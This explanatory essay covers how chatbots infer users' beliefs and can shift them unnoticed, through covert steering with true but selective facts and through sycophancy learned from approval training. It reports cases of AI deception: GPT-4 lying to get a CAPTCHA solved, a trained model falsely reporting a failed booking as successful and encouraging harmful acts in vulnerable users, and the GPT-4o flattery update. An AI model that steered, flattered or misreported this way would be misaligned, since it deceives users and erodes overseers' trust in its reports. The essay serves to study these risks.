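# Unnoticed belief change and harm from chatbots that infer what users think

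## What it means for a chatbot to infer a mind and change a belief unnoticed

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to continue a conversation from enormous quantities of text. People ask them about money, health, politics and their private lives, and a good answer depends on what the person already knows, what worries them and what they hope to hear. A chatbot that can infer these things can explain better, but it can also use them to change the person's opinion, and the person may not notice. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this, and they distinguish between things that everyday words such as "belief" and "noticing" group together.

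Someone might tell an assistant that they have some savings in a current account, that thinking about it stresses them out, and that they wonder whether they should start investing or whether that would be stupid. The message gives no age, income or level of education. A human reader would still guess that the writer is anxious about money and knows little about investing, and a language model can make the same guess.

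### Theory of mind and the user model

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to infer what another person believes, wants, intends or feels, and to predict their behaviour from it. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Nguyen separates two kinds of evidence that language models have theory of mind. The evidence is behavioural when a model correctly answers questions about a character who holds a false belief, and representational when researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks what the character believes.

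Neither kind shows that a model understands minds as people do. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue that researchers who credit a machine with theory of mind are really describing the prediction of behaviour. This matters little for influence, because a prediction about which sentence will calm a nervous saver is useful whether or not the system understands nervousness.

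A user model is a system's picture of a particular user, including their traits, beliefs and intentions. It can be stored as text or held in the system's internal activity. Personalisation means changing what the system says, or how it says it, based on that picture. The information in a user model can come from the user's statements, a memory feature, or inferences from the user's wording.

The simplest case is when users say what they think. If the saver had written "I am new to this and I worry about losing money", the assistant would have had nothing to infer.

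Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next, and they have changed quickly. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, the feature began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the system wrote during a chat, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. The version it began to release in June 2026 builds a running picture of the user from many conversations without being asked. It is meant to pick up what OpenAI calls implicit preferences, among other things.

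Even the older notes often recorded users' mental states. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of them from the chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users donated. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request from the user to save anything. About half of the notes (52%) recorded a mental state, most often a desire, less often an intention, an emotion or a belief. One recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, so a note that someone is anxious about money would be plausible. A language model judged that 77% of the notes stated or paraphrased what the user had written, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the note read "User likes Nirvana," which is probably true but is not something the user had said.

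A chatbot can infer things about a user from their wording within a single conversation, without saving a note. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends that a user model include the person's level of expertise, which the system infers from their vocabulary and the complexity of their questions. In the saver's message, the evidence is the word "stupid" and the absence of terms like "index fund". Users have limited means of checking such inferences. ChatGPT can list the past chats or saved notes that contributed to a reply, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

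In practice the sources mix. The handbook's update rule is

$$U_{t+1} = \text{Update}(U_t, (u_t, a_t, \text{feedback}_t)),$$

which makes the next user model $U_{t+1}$ a function of the present one and of the latest exchange, including any feedback. A guess about anxiety in one conversation can in this way become a premise of the next. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a design for personalised chatbots, keeps a person's current inner state apart from stored facts and preferences. It includes a term $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, the probability that the user will be in state $s_t$ given their previous state and the system's last action. With such a term a designer can have the system choose words that will settle a worried person. The same term, unaltered, would let it choose words that keep the person worried.

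### Belief and belief shift

For experimental purposes a belief is usually a number. Participants rate a statement, or a preference between two options, on a scale of 0 to 100, then have a conversation, then rate it again. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first:

$$\Delta b = b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose the saver rates "I should start investing this year" at 40, slightly on the side of no. If a conversation moves them to 70, a shift of +30, they have changed position. If it moves them to 10, a shift of −30, they hold the same position with far more confidence. The second shift should also count as a change of belief, because a person at 10 will probably ignore advice that a person at 40 would have listened to.

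*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) scores the strengthening of a belief separately from a flip to the other side. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health. A move from 60 to 90, or from 40 to 10, counts as strengthening, and a move across the midpoint of 50 to the side the model was arguing for counts as a flip. A flip can therefore be a smaller shift than a strengthening, as when one person moves from 45 to 55 and another from 60 to 90. Both kinds of change occur in politics. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on average, while chatbots that shared a voter's preference strengthened it.

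The scale is imprecise in some ways, since a rating of 50 may come from someone who is torn or from someone who has never thought about the matter. The number's meaning also varies. In the finance experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, it was the share of a hypothetical sum ($1,000 for the Americans) that a participant would put into one of two funds. People may also change their ratings simply because they spent a few minutes on a subject. For that reason, a third of the participants read static cards that leaned towards one side instead of talking to the chatbot. The researchers then compared the odds that a belief flipped or strengthened after a chat with the odds after reading the cards.

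### Persuasion, manipulation and the three replies

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. This is usually what people mean by persuasion when they contrast it with manipulation in ordinary speech. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the listener's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Nudging changes how options are presented, for instance by putting one first.

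The assistant could answer the saver in several ways, all of them drawing on the same two inferences, anxiety and inexperience.

The chatbot might adapt helpfully by avoiding jargon, asking whether the saver has debts or an emergency fund and when they will need the money, explaining that investments can fall as well as rise, and keeping a calm tone throughout. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024), an early survey of the benefits and risks, describes this kind of adaptation, in which a system fits its tone and content to what it infers about the listener. Suppose the saver moves from 40 to 65.

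The assistant might flatter the saver, who leans towards leaving the money where it is and would like to hear that this is fine. It praises their caution and tells them to trust their instincts, and they move from 40 to 15. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Street suggests that training on users' approval may reinforce it, because answers that please in the moment can work against what a person wants in the long run.

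Or it might steer covertly. Suppose the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on a high-risk fund and has instructed the model to favour it. The model then has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without the user's knowledge. The assistant tells the saver, accurately, that inflation is eating into their savings and that the fund has grown well over ten years. It leaves out the fees and the year in which the fund lost a third of its value. It mentions inflation twice because worry will move this person, and the saver's belief shifts from 40 to 65. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied incentives of this sort by measuring belief shifts in 1,035 conversations about everyday advice.

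Helpful advice and covert steering have produced the same belief shift, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the shift alone. Fact-checking would not separate them either. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Omission is hard to police because good teachers routinely leave things out. Street counts leaving out what the listener already knows as a helpful adaptation, but also lists selective omission among the influences that users will find hard to identify and therefore hard to challenge.

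### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways in which manipulation can wrong a person. Process harm comes from the manner of influence, because bypassing someone's judgement fails to respect it, even if the attempt fails or the person benefits. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests. The saver suffers only process harm if they read the pitch for the fund and aren't persuaded, but suffers outcome harm as well if they invest their emergency money and lose it. The law does not always recognise both. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results, and forbids subliminal or exploitative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

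Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues compute it as the share of replies that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with the group that read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues found that high propensity does not reliably go with high efficacy, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

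Both proxies are imprecise. Efficacy includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, and ethical rules prevent experimenters from causing the real losses that matter most. The eight cues would probably count the repeated warnings about inflation as an appeal to fear, but they do not include omission or flattery. Flattery also fits poorly with a definition that requires manipulation to be deliberate. Although nobody decided that it should, the flattering reply played on the saver's wish for reassurance and left the saver worse informed and more certain.

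### Three things a person may fail to notice

"Without noticing" is also ambiguous. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a much-cited review of how well people can report on their own thinking, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, sometimes unaware that it had any effect, and sometimes unaware of their own response. Someone talking to a chatbot could fail to notice in any of these three ways.

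A person may not notice that anyone is trying to influence them. The saver does not know about the commission and takes the reply for neutral advice. This matters because people reinterpret an attempt at influence when they recognise how it works, according to the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory summarised in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). A general notice that replies are personalised may not prompt this recognition, since it need not reveal when or how the system adapted a particular answer.

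A person may also mistake the cause of their change of mind. The saver might know that the assistant earns a commission and still believe that the ten-year growth figure persuaded them, when the main cause was the repeated talk of inflation. Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their own judgements, they rely largely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such judgements. The saver would then believe the growth figure persuaded them because it is a plausible reason to invest.

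A person may not even notice that their mind has changed. Asked afterwards, the saver says they had always leaned towards investing. To detect this, a researcher has to record the person's first opinion and later ask them to recall it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which Bem and McConnell did this. People whose attitudes had shifted reported that they had thought the same a week earlier.

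Studies of chatbots often measure only whether people notice an attempt at influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted certain titles, then asked whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, towards which products. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against manipulative design in chatbots. Participants could flag suspicious passages and afterwards rated their own awareness of them. One type of warning made people comply less often without measurably increasing flagging or reported awareness, so resistance and noticing do not always increase together.

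Asking whether anyone tried to steer them works tolerably for the saver who received the sales pitch but badly for the one who received flattery. Nobody was trying to influence the second saver, who would be correct to answer "no". A researcher who asked only that question would record no problem, even though the saver's belief had moved 25 points.

### Where the views part

One view is that the main danger is covert steering, in which a system that can infer what a person thinks chooses words that will persuade that person, on behalf of whoever controls it. A second view is that the harm comes from ordinary training for approval, which rewards agreement and reassurance without anyone meaning to mislead. A third is that both dangers are overstated, because tailoring adds little to persuasion and people are harder to persuade than laboratory results suggest. These views differ on questions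 that evidence can address: whether chatbots form a usable picture of what users think and become more persuasive by using it, whether people notice, which subjects carry the most risk, whether errors and biases in the picture make the harm worse, and whether a small average effect hides serious harm to a few people.

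## The case that inferring users' thoughts allows covert steering

Winnie Street, a researcher at Google, made an early version of this argument in a 2024 survey. Street starts from several studies suggesting that people's ability to deceive depends on foreseeing and influencing what others will think. A chatbot that is sensitive to what its users know, and to what they could come to believe, would have the same opportunity to deceive them. In Street's main example, from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model convinced a person that it was a human with a visual impairment so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs).

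That was an outright lie, which a suspicious person could have challenged. Street considers the problem worse when a chatbot influences users through omissions or slight emotional pressure, which they can't easily challenge. The deception could arise by accident from a model's own tendencies, or developers and bad actors could use it to sell products or win votes. Street adds that such uses could become common because adapting a powerful open model is becoming cheap.

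According to the survey, a system could more easily manipulate, deceive or out-negotiate its users if it made more accurate inferences and tracked more layers of belief. "I think you believe that she knows" has three layers. In negotiation simulations that Street cites, software agents scored higher the more layers they tracked, up to five. Nguyen also expected better theory of mind to allow more targeted deception, but judged that models' ability at the time was limited and unreliable.

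### Hidden influence

When every statement in a reply is true, it isn't obvious what the user can object to. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which predates today's chatbots, offers an answer by defining manipulation as hidden influence on how someone decides. This separates it from open persuasion and from coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative. A person with a gun to their head still knows what is happening and why they comply. Akbulut and colleagues instead define manipulation by whether the influence gets round a person's reasoning. Susser and colleagues accept that someone can reason well and still be manipulated, because their test is whether the person is aware of the influence.

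Susser and colleagues give an example of manipulation that involves no falsehood. You plan to spend the evening drinking martinis, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends share accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them, without telling you why, and you decide not to drink. This counts as manipulation even though you endorse the decision. If other friends openly displayed martinis in front of you, that would be temptation, because you would know what they were doing and could take it into account. The saver whose assistant earns a commission can't take the commission into account, because they don't know about it.

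Susser and colleagues list three marks of manipulative practices: they are hidden, they exploit a weakness in how someone decides, and they target particular people. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary, but targeting makes the influence more effective and therefore more worrying. A user model matters here because it can record both the weakness and who has it. Susser and colleagues apply their test to a leaked Facebook document. An Australian newspaper reported in 2017 that the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that it targeted advertisements this way. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice would be manipulative beyond doubt, and that the only open question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

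The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. No influence is fully disclosed, and even a graphic warning on a cigarette packet does not explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues reply that people depend on reliable assumptions, and that an influence is hidden when it undermines them. Smokers assume that health officials put the warning there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated. The same test distinguishes between chatbot omissions that look alike. Users assume that an assistant leaves things out because they are irrelevant or already familiar. Skipping the definition of inflation for an economist is consistent with that assumption, but leaving out a fund's fees to earn a commission undermines it.

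Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone who intends to hide it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, and that they may manipulate people without any designer wanting them to. It suggests that unintended manipulation may be the greater threat. An account based on intention therefore fits the commission well, but leaves out the accidental deception that Street also had in mind.

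### Steering as a repeated choice

A chatbot can also adjust its influence as it goes, which a poster or a packet warning cannot. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described this difference for search engines and news feeds. An ordinary nudge, such as a cafeteria putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake, is the same for everyone. Google Maps, by contrast, works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its advice, using live data about that driver and everyone else on the road. Yeung calls this kind of nudge a hypernudge. The company uses the data to adjust what the person sees next, combines them with data from the whole population to refine the system, and keeps them for other uses. One change can also reach millions of people at once.

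Conversation suits this loop well, because each answer from the user reveals something about how the previous reply went down. The system infers the user's state from the conversation, predicts how each possible reply would change it, and gives the reply that best serves its objective. It then observes the user's answer, updates the user model and repeats the process. The choice of reply is a maximisation:

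$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s_t} U_t(s_t) \sum_{s_{t+1}} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\, R(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the reply at turn $t$ and $A$ is the set of replies the system could give. A state $s_t$ is a condition the user might be in, such as being anxious about money, and $U_t(s_t)$ is the probability that the user model assigns to it. The term $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$ is the predicted probability that reply $a$ will move the user from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The objective $R$ is a score for how good the new state is in the view of whoever set that objective. The sums average this score over the user's possible current and next states, and "arg max" means the reply with the highest average.

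Suppose $R$ is 1 if the saver decides to buy the fund and 0 otherwise, and the user model assigns a 0.8 probability that the saver is anxious. A reply about inflation would persuade 50% of anxious savers but only 10% of relaxed ones. A reply about the fund's past growth would persuade 30% of anxious savers and 40% of relaxed ones. The expected value of $R$ is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$ for the inflation reply and $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for the growth reply, so the system talks about inflation. If the saver answers calmly and the probability of anxiety falls to 0.2, the expected values become 0.18 and 0.38, and the system switches to growth.

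A chatbot could behave roughly as this formula describes without any company programming the formula into it. The formula covers only the next reply. A system that planned further ahead might begin with a friendly question asked only to find out what worries the saver.

The same user model and predictions would work just as well if $R$ scored how well the saver understood the risks. People who hold this view find that worrying because whoever controls the assistant could change $R$ without changing anything the user can see.

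### Steering with true statements

The replies in this loop can all be accurate. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund is a good investment. Ten facts bear on the question, five in favour and five against. The user's odds are the probability that the fund is a good investment divided by the probability that it isn't, so 50% is odds of 1. Each favourable fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable fact divides them by 1.5. A user who hears all ten facts ends up back at 50%.

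An assistant that mentions only three of the favourable facts raises the odds to $1.5^3 = 3.375$, which is a probability of $3.375 / 4.375$, or about 77%. The user's belief has shifted by 27 points without any false statement for a fact-checker to correct.

A user model makes the selection more effective because people differ in which facts move them. Suppose that for this user, three of the five facts on each side each shift the odds by a factor of 2, and the other two make no difference. Hearing all ten would still leave the user at 50%. If the assistant picks the three favourable facts that matter to this user, the odds rise to $2^3 = 8$, or about 89%. If it picks three of the five favourable facts at random, the user ends up at 77% on average.

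In this example, leaving out one side accounts for 27 points of the 39-point shift, and a salesperson with a script could do the same. The user model adds the other 12. These proportions depend on the invented numbers, and the user model would add nothing if every fact moved everyone equally. But the calculation suggests that one-sidedness could cause much of the harm even when the system has learned nothing about the person.

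A user who knew how the assistant chose its facts would not move at all. Suppose a motivated assistant can always find three favourable facts, whether the fund is good or bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, has the user multiply their odds by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{hearing three favourable facts} \mid \text{good fund})}{P(\text{hearing three favourable facts} \mid \text{bad fund})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1,$$

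which leaves them at 50%. The steering works on people who treat a selection as if it were a fair sample.

### Steering a listener who knows

A speaker can sometimes steer even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is trying to do, as the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits.

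The prosecutor can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but by law has to report the full result. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and clears them with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are these:

| | Result points to guilt | Result clears the defendant | Total |
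|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the defendants whose results point to guilt are guilty, so the judge's belief in their guilt is 50%, just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. A fully revealing investigation would produce 30 convictions. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, since acquitting everyone and following the results both give 70 correct verdicts.

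The judge's average belief never moves. It is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit rationality places on the speaker, whose problem is

$$\max_{\tau} \; E_{\tau}[v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\tau}[\mu] = \mu_0.$$

The listener's belief is $\mu_0$ before the message and $\mu$ after it. The speaker's payoff is $v(\mu)$, and $\tau$ is the distribution of $\mu$. The speaker can choose any $\tau$ whose average is $\mu_0$. This helps the speaker when the listener's action depends on a threshold. A judge who is 30% sure of guilt will acquit anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing if some messages lower that belief to zero. Because the average must stay at 30%, lowering the belief in some cases lets the prosecutor raise it in others to 50%, the threshold for conviction.

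A fund company could do something similar with a suitability quiz inside its chatbot. Suppose the fund is right for 30% of users, and the quiz recommends it to all of them and to 3/7 of the rest. Even users who know how lenient the quiz is could find a recommendation just good enough to act on. A researcher who measured only the average change in belief would record zero, although 60% of users had bought a fund that none of them would have bought before the quiz.

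The result depends on the strong assumption that the speaker can't distort or conceal the findings. An ordinary chatbot can leave out anything, so the prosecutor is a poor model of it. The example better fits systems that follow a fixed, known rule, such as a quiz that a regulator has inspected. Disclosing the rule would stop the selective facts in the earlier example from working, but it would not protect the judge.

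### When a platform profits from misleading its users

A company might still prefer to give honest advice, since customers who feel cheated leave. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) works out when misleading them is more profitable. In its mathematical model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, each of either high quality (worth 1) or low quality (worth 0). A user of a low-quality product eventually receives bad news that reveals its quality. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive surface or delayed drawbacks postpone the bad news for a while. One example in the paper is mobile games that let new players win early.

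Users know that glossy products exist and allow for this when no bad news arrives, but they don't know that the platform can tell in advance which products will be glossy for them. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language summary, explains that the platform learns this from the experience of similar users. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that users mistakenly draw no conclusions from what the platform chooses to offer.

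In a simple example of this incentive, a user thinks that products A and B each have a 50% chance of being good. Half of all bad products are glossy, and no good ones are. The platform charges what the user believes a product is worth, here 0.50. It can see that B is glossy, and therefore worthless, and that A is not, which raises the chance that A is good to two in three. If the platform made an honest offer of A, the user would pay 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average. But there is a one in three chance that A is bad, in which case the user will find out and stop paying. If B's gloss lasts indefinitely, the user never learns that B is bad. The user grows more confident in B, the price climbs towards 0.67, and the platform earns more than it would by offering A.

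The outcome depends on how quickly gloss wears off, a rate denoted $\rho$. When $\rho$ is high, users soon discover bad products, so the platform makes more money by guiding them to good ones. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra knowledge then benefits both the platform and its users. When $\rho$ is low enough, the platform gains, but users and society as a whole lose. Offering more products can then make things worse. If there are already many products and users initially see little difference between them, each new one makes it more likely that the platform will have something glossy to offer.

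A person who follows a bad restaurant recommendation finds out that evening, but may hold a high-risk fund for years before it loses a third of its value. The model therefore gives a reason to expect more harm where people learn slowly from their mistakes. However, it is theoretical and contains no data on how quickly people learn. It also covers only the choice of product, whereas a chatbot could choose the words that describe the product too, and so might make it glossier.

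### What the argument assumes

These examples all assume that the system's picture of the user is accurate enough to be useful. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform identifies glossy products perfectly, though they say their main results hold without this assumption. In the ten-fact calculation, the assistant loses some of its advantage if it guesses wrongly what matters to the user. If only one of its three facts matters, the user ends at 67% instead of 89%. Some of the evidence casts doubt on whether chatbots form such pictures reliably. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that o3, an older OpenAI model, did no better than chance at steering a rational program when it had to find out the program's beliefs and values for itself. Yet o3 persuaded human targets better than human persuaders did.

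The argument also assumes an objective that conflicts with the user's interests. Inferring what users think doesn't create such an objective, and most of the examples assume one, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do with their prosecutor. Experiments that instruct a chatbot to pursue a hidden objective also build in the conflict, so they can show what happens when it exists but not how often it does. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the conflict instead follows from ordinary profit-seeking and disappears when gloss is short-lived. Their suggested remedies include support for new platforms that can credibly commit to different uses of data.

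The argument depends most on the assumption that users fail to discount what they hear, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their result would not hold without it. If users treated every departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its extra knowledge. But discounting is hard in practice, because a user sees only one conversation, with no record of the facts the assistant left out and no way to compare the reply with what someone else would have received. A user who discounts everything also loses the benefit of honest advice.

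Yeung doubts that telling users more would be enough. People rarely read privacy policies, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading them all would take 244 hours a year. A company also can't ask for consent to uses of data that it hasn't thought of yet. A cafeteria sign explaining that the fruit is at the front to encourage people to choose it might make the arrangement honest, but would probably weaken its effect. A company that profits from a nudge therefore has little reason to disclose it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people reason well in familiar surroundings but haven't yet caught up with what platforms can predict. They leave open whether manipulation could continue once users got used to it.

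## The case that training for approval does the harm without anyone intending it

On the second view, the harm can happen without anyone intending it, whereas most of the examples of covert steering needed someone with a motive, such as a company that earns a commission on a fund. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. A model trained this way can learn to detect what users would like to hear and say it, even if its developers only meant to make it more helpful. A typical victim would be the saver who went from 40 to 15 on the question of investing after the assistant praised them for leaving their money in the bank.

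### Why flattery pays

Chatbots learn much of their manner through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, people or automatic scorers grade them, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the highly graded ones more likely. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that human graders pass their own biases on to the model. People favour information that supports their existing beliefs and conclusions that comfort them. They reward validation because it feels good at the time, whether or not it helps anyone later.

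Suppose a user holds a mistaken view, and the model can either correct it or agree with what it guesses the view to be. Users approve of a truthful reply 55% of the time, of agreement with their real view 70% of the time, and of agreement with a view they don't hold 30% of the time. If the model guesses correctly with probability $p$, flattery earns more approval than truth when

$$0.70p + 0.30(1-p) > 0.55, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.625.$$

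If a model guesses users' views no better than a coin toss, flattery gets 50% approval, which is less than it would get by telling the truth. If 80% of its guesses are right, flattery gets 62%, and at 95% it gets 68%. Better inference therefore increases the approval a model gets from flattery, even though the rule for rewarding it hasn't changed.

The figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If users approved of unwelcome truths only 45% of the time, flattery would win more approval than honesty once the chatbot guessed users' views correctly more than 37.5% of the time. Many users also state their views outright, so the simplest flattery requires no theory of mind. A chatbot that can infer views can also flatter people who only hint at what they think.

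A model can get even more approval by flattering only the users whose views it can guess well. Suppose it guesses the views of half its users with 90% accuracy and those of the other half no better than chance. It would get 58% approval on average by flattering everyone, and 60.5% by flattering the first half and telling the others the truth. Training for approval would then favour a model that treats users differently depending on how well it can guess their views. A tester who gave no sign of having an opinion would see only the truthful replies.

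### Whether people prefer agreement

The calculation assumes that people like agreement more than correction. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. On a test that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody challenged their answers.

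Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. People also found it less satisfying than any other version and trusted it less than the uninstructed one. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

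However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the uninstructed one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. If these results hold generally, training for approval would make chatbots about as sycophantic as people like, rather than increasingly sycophantic. But in Naveed and Fain's test, a model at that level still ended up wrong on four questions in ten when challenged.

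### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that training can produce selective flattery. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they used the ratings to adjust the model, then ran another round.

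In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users discussed their problems as they might with a therapist, and some wanted support for violence, theft or drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage these users because they rewarded it for doing so. Before training, it had almost never behaved like this, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

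Probably not everyone would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy experiment again with only 2% of users who would. They gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The backgrounds didn't have to mention gullibility, because the model could tell the two groups apart by other differences.

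Williams and colleagues point out that ratings from users are riskier in this respect than ratings from paid graders. A model usually has no information about the grader who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that graders share. But a conversation with a user reveals something about the person who will rate the reply, and the model can exploit that too.

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When 2% of users were vulnerable,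 there was no difference in scores.

The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in a small group of users. It doesn't show that 2% of real people have that weakness, because the researchers wrote both the weakness and its frequency into the simulation. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems, though even these are small by current standards. Williams and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human ratings produced models that misled the raters about whether answers were correct. The stakes in that experiment were lower, and the models could not tailor their behaviour to individuals.

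### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that work appeared, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on the approval of real users. It completed the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions that Sunday, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

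The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the error to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test of the thumbs-up reward alone. The episode therefore fits the theory well but can't show how much of the flattery came from that reward.

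OpenAI's usual tests gave good results before the release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users in a small trial and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also helped train the model, so the trial was a poor way to detect a fault that users liked.

### How agreement strengthens a belief turn by turn

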